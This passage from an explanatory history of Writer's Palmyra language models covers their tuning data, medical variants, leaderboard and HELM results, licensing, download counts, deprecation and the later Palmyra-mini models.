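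The score is a poor measure of how useful a model is. GPT-2, a small base model, beat Palmyra-instruct overall because the classifier looked only at whether an output resembled an answer. AlShikh and colleagues deliberately left quality out and called the score a necessary but not sufficient test for a chat model. The comparison between models is also uneven. The paper's baseline figure for the smallest LLaMA model comes from plain prompts, but its baselines for the two larger ones are figures it reports elsewhere for prompts with extra wording.

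Adding the wording of Alpaca's template around each request raised the smallest LLaMA model's score from 0.34 to 0.74 without any further training. The template may therefore account for part of what users saw when they followed Writer's sample code.

In another experiment, AlShikh and colleagues tuned two LLaMA models on a public dataset and found that the score levelled off at 0.90 to 0.95 after about 8,000 examples. If Palmyra learned at a similar rate, most of the 70,000 records would have affected what it wrote more than whether it answered at all. Palmyra-instruct scored lower, but its training data and prompts may have differed from those in the LLaMA experiment, so its score does not show whether it learned at a similar rate.

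### Palmyra-Med and its paper

Palmyra-Med-20b was the only specialist model available to download. Writer announced the research behind it on 22 July 2023 in a summary titled *Palmyra Med*. *Palmyra Med* describes fine-tuning two base models, Palmyra Large and a 40-billion-parameter model, on the same medical questions.

The questions came from two public datasets. PubMedQA contains research questions with yes, no or maybe answers, normally accompanied by the abstract of a paper. MedQA contains multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and a model mostly has to answer them from what it learned in training.

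On the model card for *palmyra-med-20b*, Writer listed 150,000 examples from PubMedQA as 75% of the data and 10,178 from MedQA as 25%. By count, the shares are 94% and 6%. The figures would fit together if Writer repeated each MedQA question about five times, making about 50,000 examples and bringing the total to the 200,000 given in its summary. Experts had labelled only 1,000 of PubMedQA's questions, so most of the 150,000 must have come from the much larger part that its creators generated automatically.

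Writer trained the models with AdamW, a standard method for adjusting parameters, and used a schedule that raises the size of the adjustments at first and then lowers it. It reported these accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Free download | PubMedQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmyra Large | Yes | 49.8 | 31.2 |
| Palmyra-Med-20b | Yes | 75.6 | 44.6 |
| 40B base model | No | 64.8 | 43.1 |
| Palmyra-Med-40b | No | 81.1 | 72.4 |

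Tuning raised Large's score by 26 points on PubMedQA, where the answer is usually in the text, and by 13 on MedQA. Some of the PubMedQA gain probably came from learning the answer format, since 150,000 tuning examples had the same form as the test. A comparison with a version of Large tuned on ordinary requests would have shown how much the medical content added, but neither the card nor the summary includes one. Neither gives a reason why the same MedQA questions raised the 40B model's score by 29 points, more than twice the gain for Large.

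Writer's *Meet Palmyra Med, a powerful LLM designed for healthcare*, published on 2 August 2023, advertised that Palmyra Med had scored 81.1% on PubMedQA, beating both GPT-4's base model and a medically trained person, who scored 78.0%. That score came from the 40B model. The free 20B version scored lower than the human, and its 44.6% on MedQA was far below the 86.5% of Google's Med-PaLM 2, as the survey *Large Language Models* (2024) reports.

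Writer also gave customers and downloaders different impressions of how ready the models were. In the announcement, it suggested using them to rewrite drug warnings for patients and summarise doctors' notes, but on the 20B model card it warned that the model had not been tried in practical settings and was "solely" a research tool. The card's claim that the model runs "easily" on a GPU with 40 GB of memory is optimistic, because weights of Large's size fill nearly all of that memory.

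In the announcement, Writer promised customers they could inspect "our model code, data, and weights". Anyone could inspect the 20B model's weights and the two public medical datasets, but not the 800 billion tokens Palmyra Large was trained on.

### The chat version and its borrowed data

Writer stopped relying on its linguists with Palmyra-20b-chat. Its repository, Writer's *palmyra-20b-chat* (2023), was created on 23 August and lists two public datasets, a WizardLM collection of about 196,000 records and OpenOrca, which has nearly three million. The sample code replaces Alpaca's headings with a prompt that introduces a conversation between a curious user and a polite assistant. The medical card has the same prompt.

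This tuning data was public, unlike the data for Camel and InstructPalmyra, but its origins complicated commercial use. WizardLM used a language model to rewrite simple requests into harder ones and then answer them. Some of the original requests came from Alpaca, whose data Stanford had restricted to non-commercial use. OpenOrca consists of questions with answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its creators released it under the permissive MIT licence, but OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its models' output to develop competing models.

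It is unclear how far such restrictions apply to someone who downloads a model trained on the data. Writer's Apache 2.0 licence covered only the rights Writer held, and its standard text disclaims any warranty that the work doesn't infringe other people's rights. A cautious company would have had to assess the datasets itself, or choose InstructPalmyra and trust Writer's account of the 70,000 records.

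A month earlier, AlShikh and colleagues had described many open chat models as "imitation models", which attempt to copy the abilities of closed systems such as ChatGPT. Palmyra-20b-chat fits this description. The researchers also noted that little was known about how this kind of training affected the underlying model.

### The models Writer kept for customers

The largest Palmyra model available as a free download in 2023 had 20 billion parameters. In a documentation table from about early 2024, Writer listed a 30B InstructPalmyra, a 30B finance model and several versions of Palmyra-X with 33 to 72 billion parameters, all under an enterprise licence. It trained the largest of these on more than three trillion tokens, nearly four times as many as it used for Palmyra Large. Customers had to pay for the 40B medical model, though they could run it on their own premises.

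Writer thus gave away smaller versions of two products it was selling, InstructPalmyra and Palmyra-Med. This is consistent with a motive Writer had hinted at in its launch material, which was to attract future customers through the downloads. Only Palmyra-Med has published scores for both sizes. The paid model answered 72.4% of the exam questions correctly, and the free one answered 44.6%.

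## How outsiders tested and used the models, and what became of them

Hugging Face ran the broadest independent tests of the free Palmyra models. In late 2023 it evaluated five of them for the Open LLM Leaderboard. Palmyra Large and its tuned versions scored well above Palmyra Base but below some much smaller models from another developer.

### Results on the Open LLM Leaderboard

The leaderboard ran EleutherAI's testing software on spare capacity in Hugging Face's computing cluster, according to the company's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* At first, the leaderboard used four multiple-choice tests. ARC has school science questions, MMLU has exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite popular misconceptions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible next step in an activity.

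Hugging Face added three harder tests that autumn. A staff member, clefourrier (2023), explained in *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* that the first four tests had covered "mostly knowledge and some reasoning". In Winogrande, the model chooses which of two words fills a gap in a sentence. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and answering DROP's questions about Wikipedia paragraphs requires counting, sorting or arithmetic. The model has to write its own answers in GSM8K and DROP, so it would score almost nothing by guessing.

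| Test | Guessing | Base | Camel | Large | 20b-chat | Med-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 25 | 31.91 | 35.15 | 44.97 | 43.52 | 46.93 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 55.39 | 57.62 | 71.85 | 72.83 | 73.51 |
| MMLU | 25 | 27.15 | 26.07 | 28.54 | 35.18 | 44.34 |
| TruthfulQA | Varies | 37.57 | 40.65 | 35.93 | 43.17 | 35.47 |
| Winogrande | 50 | 58.09 | 61.01 | 67.88 | 66.46 | 65.35 |
| GSM8K | About 0 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 3.41 | 3.94 | 2.65 |
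| DROP | About 0 | 4.80 | 15.00 | 5.02 | 7.70 | 11.88 |
| Average of all seven | | 30.84 | 33.70 | 36.80 | 38.97 | 40.02 |
| Average without DROP | | 35.2 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 44.2 | 44.7 |

An automated program proposed adding these scores to the models' cards. Writer displays them on the chat version's card, but not on the current cards for Base and Large. The program also opened a proposal for InstructPalmyra. That proposal was still open more than a year later, and the model's card still had no leaderboard scores in August 2026.

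The averages without DROP are the better guide, because DROP's scoring was faulty. Hugging Face explained in its post *Open LLM Leaderboard* that the software compared the words in a model's answer with those in the correct one. If the correct answer was 10 and a model wrote 10, started a new line and carried on, the software failed to recognise the number and gave no credit. It also let models write until their first full stop, which cut decimals short (12.25 became 12) and penalised models for any extra words after a correct answer. Hugging Face removed DROP about three weeks after adding it.

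Camel's score of 15.0 on DROP may therefore be partly due to shorter answers, since a model tuned on requests and responses is more likely to stop once it has answered. Hugging Face included DROP in its average, and without that test Camel's lead over Base shrinks from 2.9 points to 1.6.

On MMLU, Base and Large did only slightly better than guessing, despite Large's greater size. Palmyra-Med-20b, the medical version of Large, scored almost 16 points more than Large. Medical knowledge can't explain the whole rise, because only about ten of the 57 subjects are medical or biological, and perfect scores in all ten would have raised Large's overall score by less than 13 points.

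The medical model probably also got better at MMLU's format, since Writer had tuned it partly on multiple-choice exam questions. In the leaderboard's version of MMLU, the prompt lists four options and the software checks which letter, A to D, the model gives the highest probability. On ARC, which is also multiple-choice, the software compares the probabilities of the answers' text instead of their letters, and the medical model beat Large by only two points. Large's MMLU score may therefore understate its knowledge.

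None of the five models reached 4% on GSM8K. Hugging Face later found a fault in this test too. The software stopped reading at a colon, which "unfairly pushed down" the scores of many wordy models, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. Hugging Face replaced the whole set of tests in 2024 and has since archived the leaderboard.

### Comparison with other open models

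Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, released several language models of similar or smaller size in 2023. The comparison below uses the six tests other than DROP, and the Stability AI scores come from Hugging Face's archived results.

| Model | Type | Parameters | MMLU | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-Base-Alpha-7B | Base | 7B | 26.2 | 34.4 |
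| Palmyra Base | Base | 5B | 27.2 | 35.2 |
| Palmyra Large | Base | 20B | 28.5 | 42.1 |
| Palmyra-20b-chat | Tuned | 20B | 35.2 | 44.2 |
| Palmyra-Med-20b | Tuned | 20B | 44.3 | 44.7 |
| StableLM-3B-4E1T | Base | 3B | 45.2 | 46.6 |
| StableBeluga-13B | Tuned | 13B | 57.7 | 57.0 |

Palmyra Base was slightly ahead of Stability AI's first 7B model, which came out two months later, but it trailed EleutherAI's 2021 model GPT-J by 12 points on HellaSwag.

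The 20B models compare less well with what was available by the autumn. StableLM-3B-4E1T had a higher average than any of the five Palmyra models, and its weights take up about a seventh as much memory as Large's. It was trained on four passes over a trillion tokens, about five times as much text as Writer reported for Large. Judging roughly by parameters multiplied by training tokens, the two models took similar amounts of computation to train. Writer had put more of that computation into size, which makes a model more expensive to run.

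Palmyra still had the simpler licence. Stability AI released StableLM-3B-4E1T under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use but requires anyone who shares an adapted version to use the same terms.

### The HELM announcement

On 17 July 2023 Writer announced that Palmyra had achieved "top benchmark scores" on HELM, a Stanford University testing project. AIwire's *Writer's Generative AI Platform Breaks New Ground in HELM Benchmarking* (2023) reprinted the press release. The scores belonged to Palmyra-X, a 43-billion-parameter model that Writer sold through its platform. Writer gave no results for the models it offered as free downloads, but the release's opening paragraph credited the scores to Palmyra as a "family of large language models", so readers could easily have attributed them to the free models.

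Writer compared Palmyra-X with four models from OpenAI, Cohere and Anthropic on three tests. Palmyra-X beat the best rival on each, by 1.5 points on BoolQ, 1.1 on MMLU and 2.0 on Natural Questions, which uses questions people typed into Google.

Stanford's researchers ran the tests, but Writer chose which results to publish. HELM's paper, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, explains that Stanford designed HELM to report several measures besides accuracy, including robustness and efficiency. Writer published accuracy on three tasks and left out GPT-4, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. Its "Claude" column showed results for Anthropic-LM v4-s3, which HELM lists separately from Claude. Writer also said Palmyra had outperformed Microsoft's models, but it included none of them in its tables.

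In a second table, Writer compared Palmyra-X with two open models, Falcon-40B and LLaMA-30B, and gave Hugging Face as the source. Palmyra-X's MMLU score is 60.9%, the same as in the HELM table. Hugging Face tested downloadable models for its leaderboard, and Palmyra-X was not downloadable. Writer therefore probably placed HELM's score for its own model beside Hugging Face's scores for the other two. HELM and Hugging Face ran MMLU differently, which could change a model's score by more than the four points separating Palmyra-X from the other models.

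A similar announcement from Writer in January 2024, *HELM benchmark findings showcase Palmyra LLMs as leader in production-ready generative AI*, ranked a 72-billion-parameter model on its platform first among models "in production". Two versions of GPT-4 had scored higher, but Writer excluded them because OpenAI limited the use of one and offered the other only as a preview.

### Likes, downloads and demo apps

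Hugging Face users can "like" a model, and the site shows each model's downloads over the previous month. The counts below come from different dates between 2024 and 2026.

| Model | Likes | Downloads in the previous month |
|---|---|---|
| Camel | 112 (November 2024) | 1,433 (December 2024) |
| Palmyra Base | 40 (May 2024), 46 (May 2026) | About 1,110 (March 2026), 1,374 (May 2026) |
| InstructPalmyra | 40 (May 2024) | 231 (August 2026) |
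| Palmyra-Med-20b | 37 (May 2026) | About 1,090 (March 2026), 990 (May 2026) |
| Palmyra Large | 24 (March 2026) | About 1,070 (March 2026), 491 (September 2026) |
| Palmyra Small | 20 (May 2026) | 121 (March 2026), about 1,060 (May 2026) |
| Palmyra-20b-chat | 11 (May 2026) | About 1,100 (March 2026), 969 (May 2026) |
| Palmyra 3B | 9 (March 2026) | About 1,070 (March 2026) |

Camel received the most likes, but the number had stopped growing by April 2025, when Writer's page for the model showed 111.

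The download counts are weak evidence of use. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, so a script that fetches a model every night for a month adds as much to the total as 30 people downloading it once, while a company that downloads it once and runs it for a year adds one. Automated requests probably account for much of Palmyra's total. In March 2026, five of the six models in Writer's *Palmyra (apache 2.0 license)* collection had between 1,070 and 1,110 downloads each, although they differed greatly in size and purpose. Developers choosing models for their own projects would be unlikely to divide so evenly. The sixth, Small, had 121, but its count in Writer's listing rose almost ninefold by May, although the model had not changed since September 2023.

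Hugging Face also lists the demo apps that refer to a model. Writer's model page for Camel listed 33 in December 2024, and an undated copy of the InstructPalmyra page listed 21. These counts don't show how many people used the apps, and an app that offers dozens of models counts towards each one. By May 2026, none of the six apps on Writer's own Hugging Face page was for a 2023 model.

### What users asked and tried

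Developers had trouble with Camel's prompt. One user opened a Hugging Face discussion titled "Prompt for Camel", which had four messages on Writer's page in November 2024. In *Where do you find the Camel ones?*, a thread on the community site of LlamaIndex, a toolkit for connecting language models to documents, another user struggled to extract the model's response from its output. That user had mixed up two pieces of code, and a helper also advised limiting the response to 256 or 512 tokens.

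A user called anujn opened a discussion titled "Instruct Dataset" on InstructPalmyra's page. The title suggests a question about the 70,000 requests and responses that Writer used to tune the model but never published. More than a year later, Writer's discussion list showed no replies to it.

LlamaIndex's *HuggingFace LLM*, a worked example in the toolkit's documentation, shows Camel answering questions about an autobiographical essay by the investor Paul Graham. The program splits the essay into short passages, finds the ones most relevant to a question and gives them to Camel with the question. The example uses Camel's simpler template, so it avoids the mistake in Writer's own sample code.

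The question was what the author did growing up. Camel's answer was that he grew up in a small English town, went to a prestigious private school and studied computer science at Cambridge University. In the essay, Graham recalls writing short stories and programming an early IBM computer at school, and he studied at Cornell and Harvard. The program may have retrieved the wrong passages, but Camel's output was still a made-up childhood, with no indication that the answer was missing. LlamaIndex published the answer without comment, and the example was still online in August 2026.

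Researchers outside Writer tested the medical model as well. Open Life Science AI's *results*, a collection of test results for medical language models, includes a file for Palmyra-Med-20b dated 16 May 2024, almost ten months after Writer announced the research behind the model.

### Deprecation

Writer has deprecated at least three of the 2023 models, Base, Large and Palmyra-20b-chat, and no longer supports them. On their cards, it "strongly" advises against using them in production or for critical applications. It had posted these notices by the time it last changed each model, on 17 August 2024 for the chat version, 24 December 2024 for Base and 25 February 2025 for Large. It also changed Palmyra-Med-20b and Palmyra 3B on 17 August 2024, possibly to add the same notice.

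Writer's card for InstructPalmyra had no such notice in August 2026, and Camel's had none in December 2024. Small can't have the same notice, because the notice links to a collection created in 2024 and Writer has not changed Small since September 2023.

The deprecated files stayed available under the same licences, so a company with a working copy of Base could keep using it. But the recommended replacements were a poor fit for such a company. In 2024 the linked collection contained three 70B models for medicine and finance. Their weights need about 140 GB of memory at 16-bit precision, compared with 10 GB for Base, and their licence does not allow commercial use.

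### The Writer open model licence

Writer's own open model licence is dated 31 May 2024 (Writer, 2024). Like Apache 2.0, it lets people download, modify and share a model without paying, but most of its other terms are stricter.

| Subject | Apache 2.0 | Writer open model licence |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Allowed | Requires a separate licence, which Writer can refuse |
| Sharing the model | Allowed with the licence and notices | Non-commercial only, with notices, and subject to Writer's acceptable-use policy |
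| Patents | Grants an express licence | Grants no express licence |
| User sues, alleging infringement | A patent suit ends the user's patent licence | Any intellectual property suit over the model ends all the user's rights |
| User breaks the terms | No clause requiring deletion | Writer may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model |
| Claims by third parties | User covers contributors only for warranties or support the user chose to offer | User covers Writer for claims arising from the user's use or distribution |

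Writer defined commercial use as use "primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". A bank that used the finance model to choose investments would almost certainly need permission. The limit on commercial use does not apply to people who receive the model from a licensee as part of a finished product, but the company that builds the product still needs Writer's permission to sell it.

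In July 2024, Writer (2024) announced the medical and finance models as "open models". The label fits if "open" means only that anyone can download the weights. But start-ups could not build products on these models for free, as they could on Palmyra Base, and Writer had told such companies in 2023 that its free models were for them.

These models drew more likes but fewer downloads than their predecessors. In May 2026, the 70B finance model had 124 likes and 123 monthly downloads on Writer's collection page, while Base had 46 likes and more than 1,000 downloads.

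### Palmyra-mini and the return to Apache 2.0

Writer returned to the Apache 2.0 license on 11 September 2025 with three small models, announced in *Introducing the Palmyra-mini family* (2025). The models have 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, and two write out their reasoning before answering.

Writer built all three Palmyra-mini models on existing models rather than training them from scratch. The general-purpose version is based on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Writer's *palmyra mini MLX BF16*, the card for a version adapted to Apple computers. Writer's *Palmyra-mini-thinking-a* lists the same base model. For the third model, Writer's *Palmyra-mini-thinking-b* lists NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-1.5B, which also uses the Qwen design.

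Writer's reasons for the release were similar to those it gave in 2023. Vasudev (2025) wrote in *Palmyra-mini* that the company wanted to give back to researchers and let others build on its work. This time he made the privacy argument directly, saying that customers could run such small models on their own devices, including an iPhone. He also called the medical and finance models "open", without mentioning the ban on commercial use.

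Small models had advanced considerably. Palmyra-mini-thinking-a scored 82.87% on GSM8K, while Palmyra Large, with about 12 times as many parameters, had scored 3.41%. Some of the difference comes from the test set-up. Palmyra-mini-thinking-b scored only 42.68% on GSM8K but 92.5% on a set of harder competition problems, which suggests that GSM8K's strict scoring rejected correct answers in the wrong format. Much of the improvement also comes from Alibaba's original training.

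Writer disclosed more about these models than it had about Base. It named the models they were built from and reported a drawback of its training method. Writer trained Palmyra-mini-thinking-b with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The model became more accurate when it answered a question once. But when Writer generated 64 answers to the same question and took the most common one, the model did worse than the NVIDIA model it was built from, because its answers had become less varied.

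Palmyra-mini had 339 downloads, fewer than the deprecated Palmyra Base, in the month before Writer's *Palmyra-mini* (2025) was archived in May 2026. The Palmyra-mini announcement was still the latest article on Writer's Hugging Face page in June. Around the same time, the Writer account wassemgtk was active in a discussion where someone had asked which base model the 70B finance model was built on. Palmyra Large was still free to download in September 2026, with the deprecation notice at the top of its model card.
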